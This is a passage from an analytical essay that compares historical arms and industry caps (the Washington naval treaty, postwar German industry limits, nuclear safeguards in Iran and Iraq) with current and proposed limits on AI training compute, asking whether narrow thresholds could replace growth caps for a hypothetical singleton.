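Governments relied on notifying each other, without inspectors. Each had to tell the others when it authorised a replacement ship, when it laid the keel, and how large the ship would be. A navy scrapping a ship under the main programme had six months to remove its guns and other fighting equipment, and eighteen months to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target. Governments could rely on notification because a battleship is hard to hide during construction. Smaller violations were easier to conceal, and some Japanese cruisers secretly exceeded their limit by around a tenth.

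Japan saved a lot of money, since its navy had been taking about a third of the government's budget. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the ratio because he believed Japan would lose a building race with the United States. But many of his officers had wanted 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%. Japanese planners estimated that an American fleet crossing the Pacific would need to be about 1.5 times as strong as theirs to win. At 70%, the American advantage would be 1.43 to 1, just below that level. At 60%, it would be 1.67 to 1, so a cap that seemed reasonable to the leading power could look to the weaker one like a guarantee of defeat.

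The ban on new bases partly made up for this, because American ships would have had to fight far from a well-equipped harbour. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that Japan gained important strategic benefits from the treaty, though its naval leaders disagreed.

Competition moved to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The treaty did not limit their number, as Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes. It did limit each of these ships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and navies soon began building cruisers up to that size. A conference in 1927 failed to stop the race. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 then capped total tonnage in all three classes. Its first article, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the halt in battleship building to the end of 1936.

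The original treaty also steered effort towards aircraft carriers, which later proved more important than battleships. It let each power convert two capital ships due for scrapping into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, and both took part in the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor, where the main targets were battleships, the ships the treaty was mainly meant to limit.

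Japanese naval officers resented the London limits, and in 1934 Japan demanded naval equality with Britain and the United States, but they refused. That December Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which ended two years later. In 1937 Japan laid down the battleship *Yamato*, which had 18-inch guns and displaced more than 60,000 tons.

The ratio had restrained the richer United States more than Japan. In 1940 Congress authorised about 1.3 million tons of new warships, more than four times the capital ship tonnage that the treaty had allowed Japan. The United States could safely let a weapons cap collapse because its economy was much larger. A minimal singleton that owned only a small part of the world's wealth would be in Japan's position, because its rivals could outbuild it if its cap on weapons failed.

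### Germany's level of industry

After Germany's defeat in 1945, the Allies capped its whole industrial economy, which Rome and the Washington powers had not done to their rivals. In the Potsdam Agreement that August, the American, British and Soviet leaders banned Germany from making arms, aircraft and seagoing ships, and agreed to restrict metals, chemicals, machinery and other industries that a war economy would need.

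In March 1946 the four occupying powers, which now included France, agreed on the first Level of Industry plan, which aimed to reduce German industry to about 50 to 55% of its 1938 level. Germany could make no more than 5.8 million tons of steel a year, about a quarter of its 1938 output. The plan would ban some products, including synthetic petrol and synthetic rubber, once Germany could import what it needed. The occupiers would dismantle surplus factories and take the equipment as reparations.

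The limits soon rose:

| Date | Area | Annual steel limit (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| March 1946 | All four zones | 5.8 |
| August 1947 | American and British zones | 10.7 |
| April 1949 | The three western zones | 11.1 |

The 1947 plan allowed its two zones roughly the industrial output of 1936. In principle the limits were simple to enforce, because the Allies governed Germany, controlled its coal and could remove a plant that exceeded its quota. But they disagreed about reparations and about whether to treat the country as one economy, and in May 1946 General Lucius Clay, the American deputy military governor, stopped most deliveries of dismantled equipment from the American zone.

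At first, the steel limit did little to hold down production. Western Germany made only about 3 million tons in 1947 because it lacked coal, transport, food for its workers and a trusted currency. Output rose to about 9 million tons in 1949 and passed the limit in 1950, when it reached about 12 million. The plans did more damage through dismantling, because people had little reason to repair a factory that the Allies might take away.

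Germany's weakness also hurt its neighbours. Before the war they had bought much of their machinery from Germany, and now they had to buy it from the United States with dollars they didn't have. Britain was rationing bread at home while paying to feed its zone of Germany. In March 1947 former president Herbert Hoover warned President Truman that keeping Germany in economic chains would also keep Europe in rags.

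It is hard to say how much the caps delayed European recovery. The economic historian Alan Milward argued in *The Reconstruction of Western Europe, 1945–51* (1984) that most of western Europe was already recovering strongly in 1947, and that the crisis of that year was mainly a shortage of dollars. German output had not yet reached the cap, so the cap can explain only part of that shortage. The cap would have done far more damage if the Allies had kept it for decades.

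By 1947 the United States no longer wanted to keep Germany weak. It was more worried about the Soviet Union, and it wanted a productive Germany inside a prosperous Europe. France still feared a German revival, and it needed coal and coke from the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, for its steelworks. In 1949 the western powers created an International Authority for the Ruhr, which decided how much of the region's coal, coke and steel Germany had to export.

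In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed instead that France and Germany put their coal and steel under a common authority. He said this would make war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Six countries signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community in April 1951. Its High Authority could inspect companies' accounts, fine them and block mergers. In a severe slump it could also impose production quotas, on French steelworks as well as German ones. The western Allies then gave up the German steel limit and the Ruhr Authority.

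The Community is an example of neighbours supervising a rival's inputs to weapons without capping them. It probably wasn't what kept the peace, since American troops remained in Germany and both countries feared the Soviet Union. Narrower limits also survived, such as West Germany's 1954 promise not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. Its economy meanwhile grew faster than almost any other in Europe.

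### Did the limits spread from weapons to wealth?

If the argument for growth caps is right, leaders that begin by limiting weapons should find themselves restricting the inputs to weapons and eventually wealth. The four cases give this only partial support:

| Case | First limits | How they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Carthage | Weapons and warfare, with a fixed indemnity | Stayed much the same for fifty years, then became total |
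| Tokugawa Japan | Castles, ships and movement, with a heavy drain on income | Tightened until the 1630s, then loosened |
| Washington treaty | Capital ships, carriers and bases | Spread to smaller warships in 1930 |
| Germany | Weapons, their inputs and industry in general | Loosened from 1947 and ended in joint control |

Only Rome went from limiting a rival's weapons to attacking its livelihood, and it did so in a single step meant to end Carthage as a city. The naval limits were later extended, but only to other kinds of warship. When leaders began by burdening a rival's whole economy, they later eased the burden, either because they needed the rival's help against somebody else or because its poverty was costing them money. A singleton with no outside enemy would not need such help, so it would have less reason to ease the burden.

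The United States eventually restricted Japan's inputs, cutting off scrap metal in 1940 and oil in 1941, after the naval treaties had ended and while Japan was at war in China. Japan's leaders decided to attack before their oil ran out. This fits Monteiro's warning that containment gives a rival a reason to fight, although he developed the theory for rivals with nuclear weapons.

With only four cases, the conclusion depends heavily on which ones are chosen. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 would be an obvious fifth. It limited the German army to 100,000 men, banned tanks and military aircraft, and imposed reparations but no general cap on industry. Germany trained secretly with banned weapons in the Soviet Union, openly rejected the limits in 1935 and conquered most of Europe within seven years. Adding this case would make weapons limits look much less effective. But the victors could see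 what Germany was doing by 1935 and chose not to stop it, so the treaty may have failed more because they were unwilling to enforce it than because of the kind of limit it set.

All these cases also begin with a rival that somebody already considered dangerous. Like Allison's list of power transitions, they leave out unrestricted states that never became a threat, so they can't show whether limits were necessary. They can't separate the effect of a limit from other causes either. Fear of the Soviet Union might have kept France and West Germany at peace without a coal and steel community, and exhaustion after a century of war might have kept Japan's lords from fighting for a generation without hostages.

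None of the leaders had a singleton's powers, and none kept its limits in place for three centuries. The two that capped weapons most narrowly, Rome and the Washington powers, had no permanent inspectors. A fairer test of a narrow threshold would need inspectors inside the factories of states with no limit on their wealth. Nuclear safeguards provide roughly that.

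## Nuclear safeguards as a test of narrow thresholds

Governments have applied a capability threshold to countries' nuclear weapons without capping their other growth. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Inspectors check what those countries do with uranium and plutonium, however rich the countries become.

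A threshold of this kind can replace a growth cap only under certain conditions:

- Nobody can build the weapon without the controlled input.
- The input is scarce, so a rival can't simply buy it or dig it up ready for use.
- Inspectors can detect people making or moving it.
- The amount needed for a weapon doesn't keep shrinking as technology improves.
- Anyone who crosses the line needs longer to finish a weapon than the enforcer needs to notice and stop them.

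### Uranium, plutonium and enrichment

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which in practice means plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. To raise the share of uranium-235, a plant turns uranium into a gas and spins it through linked centrifuges, as the European Council on Foreign Relations' *The nuclear programme before June 2025* explains. Commercial power stations use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapons usually need about 90%. Plutonium barely occurs in nature, so a reactor has to make it and a reprocessing plant then separates it from the spent fuel.

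The percentages give a misleading idea of how much work remains. The table follows 25 kg of uranium-235 through enrichment, assuming that the plant's waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235:

| Enrichment | Uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 | Share of the work to reach 90% already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 3,500 kg | 0% |
| 3.67% | 680 kg | about 60% |
| 20% | 125 kg | about 90% |
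| 60% | 42 kg | about 97% |
| 90% | 28 kg | 100% |

A state that holds uranium enriched to 60% has therefore done almost all the work of enriching it to weapons grade. A couple of hundred centrifuges could do the rest in weeks or months, according to The Straits Times' *What we know about Iran's nuclear programme* (2026).

### How inspectors set the line

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, measures nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount with which the possibility of making a bomb can't be ruled out. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more. Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, seal containers, install cameras and take samples that can reveal undeclared work.

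The safeguards system is small for what it covers. In 2025 inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* (2026). That averages to about 38 inspectors in the field each day.

How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly a cheating state could make bomb components. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state would need 7 to 10 days starting from highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks from pure compounds, and three to twelve months from uranium enriched below 20%. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives a goal of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a month.

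Detecting a loss within a month is too slow in the worst case, since the components could be ready before anyone noticed. But the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the conversion times assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. Those preparations take time and might reveal the state's plans. A singleton that didn't want to rely on these delays and signs could watch such material continuously, or let nobody else hold it.

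In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the line was too high. They said that skilled designers could build a bomb with far less material, and that the IAEA should cut its significant quantities by a factor of about eight. Better design can therefore lower the threshold, but only so far, because physics rules out a nuclear explosion from a few grams of plutonium.

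### Japan and Germany

Japan and Germany grew rich without building nuclear weapons, but both have the means to make them. Japan holds about 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium at home (more than a thousand significant quantities) and over 35 tonnes more in Britain and France. Germany hosts a commercial enrichment plant at Gronau that could do a bomb's worth of enrichment work in about a day if its operators rearranged the centrifuges.

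Safeguards let both countries run these industries because inspectors can see where the material goes. Germany also accepts inspections by Euratom, the European Union's nuclear authority, as Hiroshima for Peace notes. When the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared activity anywhere in a country, it can inspect some sites there less often. By the end of 2021, 69 non-nuclear states were under this lighter regime, including Japan and Germany.

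This is good but limited evidence for the threshold reply. Both countries have so much material and equipment that either could probably build a bomb quickly, and inspectors could only raise the alarm. Both have had reasons not to build one, above all American protection. Safeguards helped by assuring each country's neighbours that they didn't need bombs of their own. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and there are only nine today, but nobody can say how many countries would have built bombs without safeguards.

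Growth in the nuclear industry also makes the threshold harder to enforce. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate up to about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% measurement error there could leave 80 kg a year unaccounted for, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors also rely on cameras and frequent checks. A singleton might have to limit the size of such plants, but it would have no similar reason to limit car factories or banks.

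### Iran's limits and the breakout calculation

Iran is a harder test, because inspectors had found undeclared nuclear work there and many governments believed it wanted at least the option of a bomb. An exiled opposition group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, and the United States, Britain and France exposed another at Fordow in 2009, as Deccan Herald's *Iran's main nuclear facilities, long in Israel's sights* recounts. In 2015 Iran agreed with six major powers to limit its programme in return for sanctions relief. It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of it, measured as uranium hexafluoride gas.

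Those numbers were meant to lengthen breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The permitted 300 kg of gas held about 203 kg of uranium, including 7.4 kg of uranium-235. That was less than a third of a significant quantity, so Iran would also have had to enrich natural uranium. Making a bomb's worth from scratch takes about 5,400 standard units of enrichment work, and starting with the permitted stock would have reduced that by about 950. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges, each capable of a little under one unit a year, so the remaining 4,450 units would have taken about a year.

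The time needed to produce enough uranium for a bomb depended on the centrifuges as well as the material already stockpiled. Ten times as many centrifuges, or the same number made ten times as efficient, would have cut that time from a year to about five weeks without breaking the limits on enrichment and stockpile. The deal therefore also restricted centrifuge numbers and research.

It was also temporary. The Security Council resolution that endorsed it was due to expire after ten years, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). A singleton would need a threshold without an end date.

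### From 3.67% to the strikes

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. Iran started enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, nearly fifty times the deal's limit, including 440.9 kg at 60%. At 42 kg per bomb, the 60% uranium was enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

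Inspectors watched most of this happen. They had verified all but 8 kg of the 60% uranium, and until June 2025 they visited Iranian sites almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). They knew much less about the centrifuges, because in February 2021 Iran had shut them out of the workshops that made and assembled the machines.

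Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Both argued that Iran was getting too close to a weapon, although the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, as The Straits Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026) reports. The strikes probably destroyed many of Iran's roughly 18,000 operating centrifuges and its only plant for turning uranium into gas. But the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* reports that the stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% is largely intact and that much of it is buried at Isfahan.

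The attacks also ended most inspections. The IAEA withdrew its staff for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation. European governments brought back UN sanctions that September, and in November Iran cancelled an agreement that would have restored access. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. When inspectors returned in June, they could visit only the Bushehr power station.

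In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the council in October that remote monitoring had found no sign of repairs at the bombed sites, but that "nothing replaces access", according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* (2026). On 13 November he reported that the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted material.

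Satellite images have provided only partial information since then. Late that month, an American research institute described a new underground site being built rapidly between two known nuclear locations. It could not determine the site's purpose or rule out a nuclear one, according to Report's *Iran said racing to build underground facility between key nuclear sites* (2026). The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said underground sites were being built because of the threat of American and Israeli attack.

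The threshold failed in Iran mainly because nobody enforced it consistently. Enforcers had four years of warning between Iran's first uranium enriched to 60% and the strikes. But the United States had abandoned the deal that set the limit, and each further step left Iran short of a bomb, so other governments could always wait for the next one. A singleton would have the authority to act at the first step, which in Iran involved only a few kilograms. It would also have to keep its inspectors in place, because bombing reduced Iran's capacity to enrich but left the outside world knowing less about its most highly enriched uranium.

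Iran's economy is also poor evidence for a cap on wealth. In 2016, with sanctions lifted, its oil exports recovered while its uranium stockpile stayed within the limit. It produced all its uranium enriched to 60% after the United States reimposed harsh sanctions on its oil and banks. Sanctions may have helped persuade Iran to negotiate before 2015, but being poorer didn't stop it from enriching uranium.

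### How the line widened in Iraq

Even a ban on bomb fuel affects some ordinary trade. Under the Additional Protocol, a stronger set of inspection rules that the IAEA adopted in 1997, states must report exports of certain non-nuclear goods, such as more than 30 tonnes of very pure graphite a year to any one country, or more than 500 kg of zirconium tubes for reactors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, also keeps a list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and nuclear uses. The list covers certain machine tools, strong steels, carbon fibres and devices that control the speed of electric motors. Exporters need a licence for these goods, but the list is specific and most legitimate buyers can still get them.

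The suppliers adopted that list in 1992 because of Iraq. The country had joined the NPT and accepted inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered a large secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. Iraq had bought much of the equipment from ordinary industrial firms.

The controls on Iraq extended far beyond nuclear goods. The Security Council had imposed an almost complete trade embargo in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and in 1991 it made disarmament a condition for ending the ban on Iraqi oil sales. From December 1996 Iraq could sell oil to buy food, medicine and other civilian goods, but any member of the council's sanctions committee could put a contract on hold. The United States did so most often, usually because it feared the goods would be put to military use. By 2002 the contracts on hold were worth more than $5 billion.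 In *Cool War* (2002), the philosopher Joy Gordon reported that American officials had blocked water tankers because Iraq might use them to carry chemical weapons, although UN arms experts had no objection.

The civilian damage was severe. In 1999 a UN panel reported that only 41% of Iraqis had regular access to clean water and that 83% of schools needed substantial repairs. The effect of the dual-use holds is hard to separate from the effects of wartime bombing, the wider embargo and the Iraqi government's own conduct. The famous claim that child mortality had more than doubled came from a 1999 survey, but Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli (2017) concluded from later surveys that no such rise had happened and that the Iraqi government had manipulated the data.

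After the invasion of 2003, American investigators found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme since 1991. Inspectors had dismantled the programme in the first years after the Gulf War, so the later holds on pumps and tankers may have added little. The controls also did not settle suspicions about Iraq. In 2001 American officials intercepted aluminium tubes that they believed were for centrifuges, but the IAEA later judged that the tubes were for ordinary rockets.

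In May 2002 the Security Council narrowed its controls on Iraq's imports, so that goods outside a specified list could normally go through. It could have done this years earlier. The controls had been so broad because some governments completely distrusted Iraq, and from December 1998 to November 2002 there were no UN weapons inspectors in the country to check how it used what it bought. A singleton with inspectors in every factory could keep a much shorter list. If it lost that access or stopped trusting the people it inspected, it would also be tempted to treat any useful machine as a potential weapon.

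### What uranium and plutonium make easier

Nuclear safeguards owe some of their success to institutions that people could copy for other technologies, such as inspectors, seals and shared lists of sensitive goods, but probably owe most of it to the materials. A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes reactors or thousands of centrifuges. Nobody can copy a kilogram of plutonium, so inspectors who know how much a country has made can check whether any is missing.

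Safeguards are also easier because the most common civilian use of uranium requires much less enrichment than weapons do. Power stations run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, so a country can generate as much nuclear electricity as it likes without holding weapons-grade uranium. If power stations needed 90%, every country with nuclear power would have bomb fuel, and the IAEA would have to choose between banning the industry and trusting it. Plutonium is closer to that situation, because ordinary reactors produce it continually and a country only has to reprocess the spent fuel to get usable metal.

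The same physical facts didn't stop every determined state from acquiring nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea left it. But each had to build large facilities over many years, which gave other governments time to respond.

A dangerous pathogen would lack most of these advantages. Its owner could grow more from a tiny sample, using equipment that hospitals and breweries also need, so an inspector would learn almost nothing by weighing the stock. AI chips are more like uranium because few companies can make the best ones, though the number needed for a given capability keeps falling.

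## Limits on AI compute: laws, export controls and treaty proposals

Most proposals for an AI threshold base it on compute, which is harder to copy than data or algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make compute easier to govern. Large training runs often need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can withhold them. Inspectors can measure how much computing power someone has. A few firms dominate several steps of chip production.

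Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors. Only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce those processors. China is building its own supply chain, so this concentration may not last.

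Compute therefore meets several of the conditions that made nuclear safeguards workable, but it is only a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a system's capabilities before training it.

### Lines that trigger duties and lines that forbid

The European Union's AI Act uses compute to decide which developers have extra duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that AI chips perform. Nvidia's H100 chip, often used as a unit of computing power, can perform 989 trillion of these a second. At 40% of that speed, to allow for time lost in practice, a thousand H100s would need nearly ten months to reach the threshold. A developer that crosses it may still train and sell the model, but must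 notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and guard against theft.

Setting a threshold of this kind in the wrong place does little harm, since the developer of a harmless model above it only has more work to do. But the threshold doesn't cap anyone's capability, so a singleton could use it to decide where to look for rivals but not to stop them.

The EU's threshold also applies to more developers over time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer that now uses a hundredth of the threshold would cross it in about three years.

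### Export controls on China

The United States has used limits on compute mainly to hold back China. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences to export advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the aim as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, for civilian as well as military purposes. Such a limit is closer to a cap on growth than to a ban on one weapon, although it covers a single industry.

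Nvidia kept designing chips that stayed just within the rules. The 2022 rules applied to chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with one another, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on H800s. In October 2023 BIS stopped testing connection speed and relied on measures such as total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia then offered the H20, which calculates slowly but has plenty of fast memory for running trained models.

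The US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, which led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge, but allowed them again that summer. In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider licences for the stronger H200, on condition that China received no more than half as much H200 computing power as American customers did. Because this cap is relative, China's supply could grow as long as America's did.

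Meanwhile, Chinese companies were renting chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to limit this access. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that to about 750 H100s.

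The new rule applies to chip suppliers as well as AI developers. Suppliers must find out who owns a data centre's customers. If the data centre won't tell them, they are presumed to know that they need a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for some American companies. This brings the number of covered countries to about 45. Chips already installed abroad can also require a new authorisation if their owner starts using them for restricted customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS exempted computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

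It is hard to tell how much the controls have slowed China. Supporters can point to the renting, which suggests that Chinese companies can't get enough good chips at home. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and former chief executive, argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. He had a commercial interest in those sales, but the controls do give Chinese customers a reason to buy from Nvidia's Chinese competitors and help them improve.

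Other evidence suggests that Chinese companies are getting around the export controls. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a computing company based in Singapore, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. Singh also reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on social media that four Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. Even if he is right, the companies may have rented the chips abroad, which the earlier rules did not clearly forbid.

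Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That is a short lead after three years of export controls, though nobody knows how much shorter it would have been without them.

### Chip quotas for most of the world

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to ration chips far more widely. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how simple restrictions on China and a few other countries became rules on who could import advanced chips, how many they could import, where they could put them and how they had to secure them.

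Close allies faced no national quota, while arms-embargoed countries stayed shut out. Most other countries got allocations, which the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expressed in advanced GPUs, the usual kind of AI chip. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, gives the figures for small orders and for companies that met strict security standards:

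| Buyers outside the close allies | Limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary buyers | 50,000 GPUs per country |
| Ordinary buyers, if their government signed an arrangement with the US | 100,000 GPUs per country |
| Approved national data centre companies | 320,000 GPUs over two years |
| Orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs | No licence needed, and not counted |

BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its allocation and refuse them afterwards. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), companies with the most trusted status also had to keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies with that status had to keep half of theirs in the United States.

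Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the framework would keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI in the United States and closely allied countries while spreading American AI globally. BIS added that the framework would keep advanced models away from malicious actors. The quotas capped growth in compute, which suited Sullivan's aims much better than the one BIS added. At 40% of full speed, 50,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months, the level at which BIS proposed to control the export of a model's weights. A country could therefore have stayed within its quota and still trained a model that BIS considered sensitive.

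Four months later, amid protests from industry and American allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework. The Trump administration said the rules would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Poland, a NATO member, was one of those countries. The framework was not formally repealed until the rule of November 2026.

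Nobody enforced the quotas, so there is no evidence of how they would have affected economic growth or China's supply of chips. But the episode shows how a limit aimed at one rival can spread to other countries. Because chips could reach China through third countries, the United States first tried to cap those countries' imports and later made more of them apply for licences. That spread also met resistance when a new US government dropped the caps on friendly countries.

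A singleton would have less need for quotas on how many chips each country can buy, because it would already govern those countries. It could inspect a data centre in Malaysia without limiting the country's chip purchases.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They think that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, and that the world should postpone building one, potentially for decades. Their draft treaty would forbid training above a certain size and supervise much of what remained:

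| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Any other training | Above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Keeping chips in one cluster | Above 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in a registered, monitored facility |

The highest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, is a tenth of the EU's threshold and less than developers already use to train some models. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using those models. The American rule on remote access is much looser, since a Chinese company that rented 750 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days.

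The limits on training and on chips support each other. Sixteen H100s running continuously at lower precision and half their maximum speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore train small models, but training a forbidden one would be impractical.

The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto changes to the rules. Members would have 120 days to register their clusters. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve any monitored training run in person, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. If sanctions and diplomacy failed to stop a violator, members could sabotage its data centres or bomb them as a last resort.

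This coalition would do one of the jobs people want a minimal singleton to do, but it would not be a singleton, because its two leaders could deadlock and neither would outrank the other. The draft's limits are also meant to end once researchers can show that superintelligence is safe enough to build, whereas a singleton that feared rival superintelligences would need its limits for as long as it wanted to stay supreme.

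### Whom the draft treaty would restrict

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Very few individuals own that many, but many universities and medium-sized companies do. These organisations could keep their chips, though they might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Military and intelligence agencies would also have to show that their large clusters weren't training forbidden models, even if they used them for something else.

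Members would also have to stop research that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on methods for spreading a training run across many small sites. They would have to restrict research into better AI chips and better ways to make them. The ban would cover funding, teaching and publishing prohibited research as well as doing it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars, could continue as long as it didn't advance general capabilities.

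Scher and colleagues think few people could contribute to the forbidden research, probably thousands or tens of thousands. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers in total. Governments would interview people who had worked in restricted fields and track their jobs. They could do the same for engineers in the chip industry. The main chip companies employ about a million people, but only a small part of that workforce would be relevant.

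Under the treaty, members could not sell outsiders any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process without authorisation, even one unrelated to AI. That covers the processors in phones and many of those in cars, so a country that stayed out could face something like the broad import controls on Iraq. The coalition's leaders could also limit how many AI chips the whole world made each year, to stop anyone from building enough capacity to break out of the treaty quickly. This would cap the growth of compute, even though its purpose is to prevent a single technology.

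### Why a fixed cap weakens

A fixed cap on compute allows more capable models every year, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls from C to C/rᵗ after t years.

Scher and colleagues use r = 3, meaning that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a singleton that started with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to lower it 243-fold (3⁵) within five years, to about 4×10²¹ FLOP, to hold capability constant. A single H100 GPU running at 40% of its full speed could perform that many operations in about four months.

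The limit on unregistered clusters would have to shrink at the same rate, from sixteen H100s to one after about two and a half years and to a fifth of one after four. A powerful gaming card can do roughly as much as a fifth of an H100. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, but they doubt that anyone could monitor them all and think it would be wrong to try.

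Estimates of r range from about 3 to 60, partly because they measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes between the fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability and the rise in capability from a fixed amount of compute. A cap meant to keep a particular danger out of reach depends on how fast the needed compute falls. Scher later estimated that it falls by a factor of around 60 a year, based on how soon smaller models matched larger ones' earlier results.

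With r = 10, the cap would have to drop to 10¹⁹ FLOP in five years, which one H100 could perform in about seven hours. With r = 60, the cap would reach 4×10²¹ FLOP in 16 months. But the highest figure probably overstates what would happen under a strict cap, because developers of small models can learn from the outputs of larger ones, and a cap would prevent anyone from training larger models to copy.

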